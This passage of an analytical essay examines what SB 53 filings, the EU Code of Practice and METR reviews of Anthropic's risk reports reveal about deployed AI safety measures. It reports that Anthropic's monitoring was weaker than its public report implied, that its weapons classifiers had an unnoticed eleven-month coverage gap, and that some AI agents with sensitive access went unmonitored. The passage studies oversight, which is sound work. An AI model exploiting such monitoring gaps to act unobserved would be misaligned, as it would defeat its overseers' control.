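These provisions don't require a list of safety techniques. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons addresses the kind of risk the law mainly covers, so a large lab will probably mention it. But a product could use a watermark or a filter for insults that no report mentions.

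Transparency reports may also come late. A developer must publish one for a new or substantially modified model, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. If a lab adds a classifier to a model it already sells, it might not publish another report until it releases its next model.

The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of the report can therefore see that something is missing, but they have no such sign when a developer decides not to file a patent.

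Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but these are exempt from public records requests, so the analyst won't see them. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company as rich as Anthropic. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report violations, which may worry a lab more than the fine.

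### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The transparency chapter is for all providers of general-purpose models and comes with a standard documentation form. One reason for the documentation, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, is that companies building on a model need to understand what it can do.

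The safety chapter is much more useful for this purpose. A company that signs it agrees to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe how the company trained the model, all the safety mitigations it has implemented for the covered risks, and the limitations of those mitigations. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and list what has changed.

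The Model Report also describes, at a high level, any new safety mitigations the company intends to add to future versions. Of all these records, this description is closest to the signal the analyst wants, because it could arrive before launch. Unfortunately, the report goes to the AI Office, so the analyst may not see it.

Signatories send the AI Office the full report unless national security law prevents them. They publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercially sensitive information. A government analyst might be able to ask the AI Office for more, but an insurer's analyst would have to ask the company, perhaps as a condition of cover.

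The Overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, for example by demanding information, access to a model or its recall. Until then, outsiders had little power to check what a company disclosed under these rules.

### Public and withheld evidence

A published report can give a different impression from the evidence behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with the internal one in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Some examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

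The reviewers' best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". For someone tracking safety techniques, the finding about monitoring matters more than the overall rating. A reader of the public version would have correctly concluded that the monitoring existed but overestimated how well it worked.

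This check was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and couldn't inspect the monitoring system itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Another statement in the same report is true but leaves out the most useful detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed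 the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

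Withheld evidence doesn't always change the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was based on an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and found its evidence generally clear. Someone who read only the public version couldn't have known whether the withheld evidence would change the conclusions.

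### One classifier followed through the records

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons are another real example of a request-blocking classifier. The analyst starts again from an illustrative 50 percent probability of use and first searches for patents. No Anthropic patent is known to cover such a classifier. At the rates assumed earlier for a lab that rarely files, this absence lowers the probability to 49.5 percent.

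The August risk report is far more informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Such a gap strongly suggests that the company was using the classifiers. If the disclosure is 100 times more likely when the classifiers are in use than when they aren't, the probability that they are in use rises from 49.5 to 99 percent.

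The disclosure also shows that a classifier can be in commercial use and still fail to cover one model, or one way of reaching it, for most of a year. Neither a patent nor a system card written at launch would have revealed the gap, because Anthropic didn't know about it. The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another lapse, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored.

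The new rules might not have revealed the gap any sooner. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, which could include a lab's mistaken belief that its classifier was covering everything. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a gap that led to no known harm would probably not count as one. Under the EU Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for accepting a risk has been seriously weakened. It can't do that until it discovers the problem, and the update goes to the AI Office, so the public may not see it.

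If Anthropic had applied for a patent on the classifiers the day it published the risk report, the application might explain in more detail how they work, but the analyst normally couldn't read it until February 2028.
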